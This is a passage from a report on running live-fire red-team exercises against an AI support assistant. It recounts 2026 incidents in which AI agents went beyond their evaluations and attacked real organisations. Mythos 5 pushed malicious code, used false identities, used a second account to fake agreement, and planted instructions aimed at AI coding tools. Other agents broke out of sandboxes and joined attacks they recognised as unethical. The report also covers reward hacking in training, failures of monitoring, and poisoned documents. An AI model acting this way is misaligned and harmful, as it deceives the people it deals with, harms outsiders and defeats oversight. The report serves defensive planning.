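In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which would be a fault in the model's own aims or conduct. It said the models had been told they were offline, so they had "arguably reasonably" taken real companies to be part of the test. The company was also somewhat reassured that its most recent model, an internal research model, had stopped without prompting.

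The September assessment gave more weight to the models' misbehaviour. Anthropic found that their reasoning was biased, discounting evidence that a target was real, and that they pursued the task recklessly. It also admitted drawing overly strong conclusions about what the models believed from what they had written.

Mythos 5's reasoning shows why the change was justified. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because it did not recognise the organisations vouching for the websites' certificates and the systems' clocks said 2026. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of the evidence without the preceding run, they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real, so the model could evidently interpret the evidence when it had no task at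 stake.

The internal model's decision to stop its attack may have been luck, which makes it less reassuring. When Anthropic restarted the run from various points, the model continued its attack in most of the new runs.

Anthropic still supports the operational explanation and believes that the incidents would not have happened if internet access had been cut off. It found no sign that the models pursued goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they had done. It acknowledged that its evidence from inside the models was weak. METR agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks.

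#### The same fault at Meta

Meta, another affected customer, said on 5 August that one of its models had also hacked a company during a cybersecurity test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). An Irregular spokesperson called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026).

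Irregular traces this fault to the single scenario in which Opus 4.7 attacked its target's namesake. The disclosures therefore describe fewer independent failures than the number of companies suggests. They also show how one supplier's mistake can reach several clients. A retailer that hires an outside red team should ask whether the team has run the same environment for anyone else, and whether anything went wrong.

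### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI had deliberately given its agents unrestricted internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and it had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Virtual machines protected AISI's own systems, and no agent tried to break out of them. Outsiders had only the models' restraint to rely on. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

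AISI ran its test 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Most were part of one sustained effort by Mythos 5 to target an open-source project that it seems to have wrongly connected with its task. The agent proposed a malicious change to the project's code, emailed the maintainers under false names, and planted instructions for any AI coding tool that might read them.

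People outside AISI resisted the attack before AISI stopped it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer that the change contained malware. The agent, which was still running, denied this, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who agreed with it. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog post that reproduces parts of AISI's technical report, includes a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to delay the second comment so that the two would not look coordinated. The maintainer refused the change.

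On the morning of 28 July, AISI's own general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code change. AISI declared an incident, stopped all related runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

The response was fast, but the detection was partly luck. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions, and an agent that met no such restrictions might have gone unnoticed. AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation while it ran. It has since searched about 40,000 earlier transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

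By 28 July, AISI's staff could also have read OpenAI's disclosure from a week earlier, an advantage OpenAI's own staff lacked in June. A strange alert from a hacking test would have looked more serious after that disclosure. AISI does not say whether the disclosure influenced anyone.

### Three failures and three delays

| | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended barrier | Sandboxes with no direct internet access | No internet access | None between agents and the internet |
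| How agents got out | They exploited flaws in the package mirror | The connection was open by mistake | They used the access AISI gave them |
| First warning to security staff | Port-sweep alert on 27 June | None during the runs | Tor alert on 28 July |
| First response | Traced to an evaluation and allowed to continue | Review from 23 July; evaluations halted that day | Investigated within minutes |
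| From warning to stopping the runs | 22 days | Runs had already ended | Within an hour |
| From going out of bounds to stopping the runs | Nearly 12 days after agents regained internet access | Runs had already ended | Up to three days |

In the last two rows, AISI's hour is a good measure of how quickly its responders acted, while the three days are how long outsiders were exposed. The retailer starts its containment clock when the attack email arrives so that it counts the full exposure.

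AISI differed from OpenAI because its staff opened the agent's transcript straight away and had the authority to stop everything based on what they read. Its isolation and detector were no better than OpenAI's. OpenAI's responders in June also investigated and found the source, but they let the run continue. This is a reason to agree before an exercise with an AI attacker that any unexplained move outside the listed targets ends the run, so that nobody on call has to decide whether to stop it.

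The incidents also show a little about how defenders perform in production. Hugging Face cut off the agents about two days after they first extracted confidential data. PyPI's automated checks removed the malicious package after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had run it. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. There are too few cases to estimate a detection rate, and they provide little evidence about AI products because the targets were ordinary software and, in AISI's case, people.

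### Bad set-ups or bad behaviour?

The operational explanation is that the people who built the tests were at fault. On this view, they told a model to hack and gave it a route to the internet, so they should not be surprised by the result. Willison calls AISI's outcome "entirely unsurprising" for this reason. Irregular similarly argues that the incident in which its environment exposed a company reveals little about any one model, because the company's site lacked common protections and most leading models could have broken into it. In September, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still described Anthropic's models as having believed a false statement about their surroundings.

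Much of this is right. At Anthropic and AISI, blocking the connection would have protected every outsider. The tasks also pushed the agents towards the edge of the test environment. Of OpenAI's 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and some of those are probably impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. In some of AISI's runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

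But the set-up doesn't explain why some runs went wrong and others in the same environment did not. At AISI, all seven models had the same open internet access. Mythos 5 had nine bad runs in 43 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35, and the other five models had none in 44. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Mythos 5 also carried out the PyPI attack in a different organisation's environment, and Anthropic found that it was more willing to go out of bounds than the other models tested. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

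The operational explanation fits the OpenAI case worst, because the agents there broke through a working barrier. METR found that they recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. OpenAI also traced some of the behaviour to training. In one task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no button for it, so it took over its machine to change the time and received a reward for succeeding. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that led to the main model in the attack.

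OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. "Rare" is hard to accept because OpenAI's own timeline shows agents leaving notes on the mirror from May, starting a new message board on 8 July, three days after OpenAI took the old one offline, and reaching the internet both before and after the repair.

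Hugging Face reported an intrusion four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved, and AISI is a government body with no model to sell. These facts don't fit the more cynical view, which Pinsent Masons attributes to some commentators, that the disclosures were a stunt to advertise powerful models.

Commentators disagree less about what the models were trying to do. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes the models in both companies' incidents as fixed on their assigned evaluations, with no goals of their own. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted too literally. This interpretation is partly reassuring, but it places more responsibility on the people who write the tasks.

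The most defensible conclusion is that the set-up determined whether anyone outside could be hurt, while how often the attacker tried to reach outside systems depended on the model. An organiser can fully control the set-up before the exercise, but can influence the model's behaviour only by choosing which model to use. If the retailer can choose the attacking model, it should ask the supplier how often the model leaves its permitted scope as well as how well it hacks. It should treat the answer as a reason for extra monitoring, never for weaker isolation.

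This problem is more pressing in live-fire tests because a well-defended product is supposed to be impossible to attack, whereas ExploitGym's impossible tasks were a mistake. If the retailer's guardrails work, its red-team agent will spend hours on a task with no permitted solution, the condition that led other agents to look elsewhere. The builders check that each attack can succeed with the guardrails off, but the problem remains because the counted runs have them on. The control team should therefore tell the agent that "no way in found" is an acceptable result, limit the length of each run, and give the agent a command that ends the run. The January incident, in which Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after failing to abort its task, suggests that the team should test that command before the exercise starts.

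## Other ways an exercise goes wrong

An exercise can do damage even if the attacker never leaves the copy. A criminal may break in, or a stranger may report the test to the police. Some exercises finish without trouble but leave the retailer wrongly believing that its assistant is safe.

### Real intruders in the test environment

A test copy of a system is an attractive target because its builders often set it up in a hurry and few people watch it afterwards. Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the US and UK governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, entered Microsoft through an old test environment. The break-in began in late November 2023, and Microsoft discovered it on 12 January 2024 (Microsoft, 2024). In between, the hackers read the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. They seem to have first looked for what Microsoft knew about them.

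Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (2024) explains how the hackers got from a test account to the mailboxes of the company's leaders. They guessed the password of an account in a test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud with its own users. The account had no multifactor authentication, so the password was enough to get in. The hackers made only a few guesses on a small number of accounts and routed them through home internet connections, which kept them below the limits that lock an account or raise an alarm.

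A test account should have been of little use to the Midnight Blizzard hackers, but they found an old test application that still had high-level access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They used it to give their own applications access to employees' mailboxes. In January, Microsoft had no evidence that the hackers had reached its source code. ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems* reports that the company later found they had.

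Microsoft says its current policy would force multifactor authentication on the same tenant if a team set it up today, but that doesn't protect an older system that everybody has forgotten. The retailer should require multifactor authentication on every account people use in the copy, and accept logins only from its own network. It should also search production for any application or account that trusts the copy, because the permission may be set in production, where a review of the copy alone could miss it.

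A login or command that matches nothing in the red team's log is the sign of an intruder. Staff may easily assume it is part of the exercise, as OpenAI's responders did with the port sweep in June 2026.

### Accounts and keys that outlive the test

Paradox, which makes a hiring chatbot, had a test account that nobody had used since 2019. In June 2025, two security researchers logged into it with an old password and found a flaw that gave them access to a client's real chat records. Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) reports that the researchers downloaded seven records, five of which included applicants' names, email addresses and phone numbers. Paradox had tightened its password rules since creating the account but never applied the new rules to it. Its earlier penetration tests had also missed the problem.

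Disabling an old account may not be enough. Paganini reports that when CISA's red team tested a water utility, it found a disabled account that owned an application with permission to read and send every employee's email. The team already had wide control of the network, so it re-enabled the account and used the application. After saving the evidence, the retailer should delete the red team's accounts and any applications those accounts own.

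An intruder can also stay logged in after a password is changed, because software often gives a user a token, a temporary pass that keeps working without the password. CISA found that neither of the two organisations it tested had a process for revoking stolen tokens (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack*).

An exception made for a test can also be left in place by mistake, and an attacker can then use it. Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024) criticises US government rules that require companies to let test emails past their own filters.

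The best control is to give every account, key and exception an expiry date at creation, so that forgotten ones stop working automatically. A monthly list of test accounts without an owner or an expiry date will show whether people follow the rule.

### Exercises that outsiders mistake for attacks

In August 2018, the security firm Lookout and the hosting company DigitalOcean warned the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the US Democratic Party's governing body, about a website that imitated the login page of its voter database. The DNC contacted federal law enforcement, and DigitalOcean suspended the account behind the site. The account belonged to a contractor that the party's Michigan branch had hired to run a phishing test (Barrow, 2018, *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test*).

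The DNC's security chief called the test unauthorised. Michigan's party chairman said his party had authorised it, although he admitted a "misstep", according to Gizmodo's *DNC Now Says ‘Hacking Attempt’ Was Just a Phishing Test*. The statements are compatible. The Michigan party could approve a test of its own staff, but the test imitated the login page for the national party's database, and nobody had told the DNC.

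A similar mistake happened in November 2025. The security company Veracode found a package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, whose name was a misspelling of a genuine GitHub package. It was built to steal credentials from GitHub's own projects and had more than 206,000 downloads. Veracode's *Malicious NPM Package Found Targeting GitHub By Typosquatting on GitHub Action Packages* now includes a statement from GitHub that its red team had made the package for an exercise.

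GitHub's red team had limited the possible harm. Hackread's *Fake NPM Package With 206K Downloads Targeted GitHub for Credentials* reports that the code quit if it was running in another organisation's project and was set to stop working after 6 November, the day before Veracode flagged it. But outsiders could not tell that it was a test. Veracode had noticed a strange user account among the targets and wondered whether it was for testing, according to The Hacker News (2025), but that was too little evidence to justify withholding a warning. GitHub's assurance that nothing was at risk covers only its own systems and data.

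Only people who know about the retailer's log of attacks can use it to tell exercise traffic from real traffic. The simplest control is to keep fake websites, packages and mailboxes inside the copy, where no outsider will find them. If an attack has to use a public service, the control team should first warn the service's operator and any organisation whose name or login page the attack imitates. The team also needs a public security contact who can confirm an exercise within the hour. An enquiry from a hosting company or a security researcher is often the first sign of trouble, so the person who answers must know whom to call.

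### Material that crosses between the copy and production

**Real customer data can get into the copy.** A developer who can't reproduce a fault with invented complaints may import fifty real ones. The red team can then read them, and so can the supplier of the red team's model if an attack succeeds. The control team can catch this by searching the copy every night for real customers' email addresses and order numbers. It can compare keyed hashes, which are fingerprints that only somebody with a secret key can calculate, to avoid handing over the addresses themselves.

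When the search finds a real customer, the exercise stops. Deleting the email is not enough, because the next reset will restore it if a snapshot contains it, and there may be more copies in transcripts and screen recordings. The retailer also needs to know who could have read the data. EU law generally gives a company 72 hours after discovering a personal-data breach to report it to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

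**Poisoned documents and memories.** Resets between runs protect the next run from poisoned documents and memories, but the documents can still reach production if somebody copies the document store between resets. This is an easy mistake to make when a launch is close, because the copy's search index already works and rebuilding it would take a night.

In the earlier example, the assistant applied a planted refund rule in 16% of runs. If the page containing that rule reached production and 200 customers a day asked the relevant question, about 32 of them, none of them attackers, would benefit from the false rule each day, and few would complain.

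The retailer should move only code and settings from the copy to production. It should rebuild the document store from approved originals and start the assistant's memory empty. Comparing fingerprints would reveal any page that differs from its approved original or has no approved original. Asking the live assistant one question about each planted rule is a useful second check.

**Transcripts in training data.** Many companies improve an assistant by training it on saved conversations. A successful fraud can look like excellent service: the customer complained, the assistant paid within two minutes, and the customer left happy. A model trained on enough of these transcripts might become more willing to pay.

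Deliberately training a guardrail on labelled attacks is sensible, but engineers can then no longer use those attacks to measure how well it handles new ones. A score that rises sharply on old attacks but barely moves on fresh variants suggests that the test has leaked into the training data. The retailer should store exercise transcripts apart from ordinary conversations and add a unique random string to each saved file, so that a search of any training set will find them. The string must go in after the run, because the assistant might otherwise read it. Before the exercise, someone should check whether the model supplier is allowed to train on what its customers send.

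### Suspended accounts and runaway bills

DigitalOcean's 2018 suspension was the right response to what looked like a crime. If a model supplier suspended the retailer's account in the same way, the assistant in the copy would stop answering, and every later attack would fail. Careless testers would count those failures as successful defences. If production used the same account, real customers would lose the service too.

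Separate accounts reduce this risk, but a supplier may suspend all of a company's accounts together, so the retailer should ask about this when it gets the supplier's consent. Between attacks, a script can send the assistant an ordinary question about a parcel. If the assistant doesn't give a sensible answer, the control team pauses the exercise and discards the runs since the last good answer.

Costs can grow much faster than the length of a run. In a typical agent, the software sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the total number of tokens sent over n turns is:

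1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 500 × n × (n + 1)

A run of 100 turns uses about 5 million tokens, and a run of 1,000 turns uses about 500 million. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, the bill rises from $15 to $1,500, though many suppliers charge less for text they have recently processed. A persistent attacker facing a well-defended assistant is likely to produce a run this long. It can also happen without an attacker, if the red team's email account sends automatic replies and the assistant answers each one.

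The billing system may warn of a runaway run hours late. An early sign is that the run has used several times the median number of tokens. The relay that holds the model key can count tokens as they pass and cut off a run at a fixed limit. The control team should record such a run as unfinished, since the attacker might have succeeded on the next turn.

### Staff who learn to dismiss alerts

In the retailer's second exercise, 70 of the 100 attacks raised an alert. If one real fraud also raises an alert in the same weeks, an analyst who assumes that every convincing alert is a test will be right 70 times out of 71. Analysts then learn from the exercise to ignore convincing alerts, including the one for the real fraud.

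The change is visible in the alert queue before it causes a loss. Analysts close convincing alerts faster than they did before the exercise, write "probably the test" in their notes, or leave the alerts for somebody else. To prevent this, the retailer can limit the number of unlabelled alerts and tell analysts how each unannounced run ended soon after it finishes. Analysts who handle a test alert properly should get the same credit as for a real one. The control team must also announce when the exercise is over.

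Google found that its compulsory phishing tests led employees to send security staff thousands of needless reports, and that employees resented being tricked. It proposes replacing the tests with announced drills in which a harmless email asks people to practise reporting it. It would measure how long the first report takes and how many arrive within 1, 4, 8 and 24 hours.

Google's case is strong for ordinary employees, whose main job in an attack is to report it, but weaker for a security desk, which has to spot unannounced attacks. A few surprise runs are therefore still worth the irritation.

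The subject of a fake message can also cause harm. ITPro's *They risk damaging confidence* describes how test emails offering paid leave angered staff at a Canadian health board, and how a false Ebola alert in a 2024 test at the University of California, Santa Cruz caused panic on campus. The retailer's red team can test the assistant just as well with messages about broken kettles.

### Passes that mean less than they seem to

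The easiest way to get a good score is to choose attacks that the defences already stop, and a red team can do this without being dishonest. Suppose a busy team takes 80 attacks from last year's library and writes 20 new ones. If the assistant resists all the old attacks and half the new ones, it scores 90%, although it stops only 50% of the attacks its developers haven't seen. The report should therefore give separate scores for old and new attacks. The control team should also be suspicious if the email scanner catches nearly everything, because few attacks then reach the later layers.

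Google complains of the opposite bias, where a test exaggerates the danger because the company removed its filters to let test emails reach employees. Without the filters, the testers also don't have to imitate a modern attacker. This is another reason to report separately any runs with a guardrail turned off.

Defenders can find out about an unannounced run from a shared calendar, an unusual invoice or a friend in the control team. The clearest sign that they have is a sudden change in behaviour, such as opening an alert in one minute instead of the usual eight, or adding an analyst to the rota. A fast response alone doesn't prove they knew, because good staff can be fast too. Starks reports that the water utility's staff took 2, 10 and 20 minutes to quarantine the three computers that CISA's red team had entered. The control team therefore needs the desk's ordinary times for comparison.

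CISA's red team also read the email of security staff at the government organisation to find out whether they had noticed the attack. The retailer's control team can search the chat records it already keeps for early mentions of the exercise. If it finds one, it should count that run as announced.

Even after a fair test, someone may change the system before launch. For example, support staff complain that the scanner is blocking honest customers, so a developer raises its threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 the day before launch. The change may be reasonable, but the test score is now for a version that customers won't use. The release software can prevent this by fingerprinting the code, prompts and settings and blocking any version that doesn't match the tested one. The retailer can't fingerprint a hosted model, so it should rerun a small fixed set of attacks before release.

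Finally, people tend to drop the conditions attached to a pass when they repeat the result. Suppose the retailer launches with an employee approving every refund over $20, because the desk was too slow in the test. Six months later, a manager who has heard only that the assistant "passed live-fire testing" removes the approval step to save money. A safer summary, still short enough for a slide, would read: "With staff approving refunds over $20, the desk contained 88 of 100 test frauds in time; this result no longer applies if approval ends."

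### Closing out the support assistant's exercise

Some of the most dangerous things an exercise leaves behind are changes to how people work. During the exercise, an engineer applied the desk's orders to the copy instead of the live system, and analysts needed a confirmation before they could suspend refunds. If nobody reverses these changes, the engineer may respond to the next real order to stop refunds by switching off a tool in the copy, which no customer uses.

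The control team works through the steps below in order. It saves the evidence before deleting anything, but if a real intruder may be using an account, it revokes the access first. Someone who did not build the copy checks the proof.

| Step | What the control team does | Proof that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the attacks | Ends all AI agents, scripts and scheduled emails | No calls from the attacker's model account for 24 hours |
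| 2. Return to normal duty | Tells the desk, engineers, model supplier and host that every alert is now real; removes the confirmation step | A harmless practice order reaches the live system's engineer and nobody redirects it |
| 3. Save the evidence | Moves logs, transcripts and attack wordings to restricted storage with a deletion date | An outsider to the red team can reconstruct one run from the files |
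| 4. Close the exceptions | Removes the alert feed, screen recording and any filter exemptions | A test email from an old red-team address gets the normal filtering |
| 5. Revoke access | Cancels keys and tokens, then deletes test accounts and the applications they own | Every saved password, key and token fails |
| 6. Delete the copy | Removes machines, mailboxes, memories, search indexes, snapshots and backups | The host's inventory is empty, and the next full month's bill is zero |
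| 7. Search production | Looks for planted pages, markers and red-team accounts in the live system and training data | The search finds one harmless marker placed on purpose, and nothing else |
| 8. Check the release | Compares the release version with the tested one | Matching fingerprints, or a retest of whatever changed |

The retailer will want a copy for retests. It can keep the scripts and invented data and use them to build a new copy, which is safer than leaving the old one running for a year. It should also renew any internet domains the exercise used, because a stranger could register a lapsed domain and receive any traffic still sent to it.

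The last document lists what the exercise did not test. Each entry needs an owner and a deadline, or it will still be on the list next year.

| Not tested | Why | Owner and next step |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of an employee's password to edit the document store | The rules gave the red team editing rights | Head of security: include in the next penetration test |
| The payment company's response to repeated refunds | The copy used a dummy company | Head of payments: agree a test during limited release |
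| Telephone calls that pressure support staff | The rules protected staff outside the exercise | Support manager: hold an announced drill within three months |
| Fraud on a Sunday night with one analyst on duty | All four unannounced runs fell on weekdays | Security desk manager: schedule one run before full release |
| Attacks that the AI attacker refused to write | The attacker's own safeguards stopped it | Red-team leader: have a person write them before release |
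| Attackers stronger than the model used | No stronger model was available to the team | Control-team leader: review whenever a major model comes out |

The manager who approves the release signs this list on the same page as the score.
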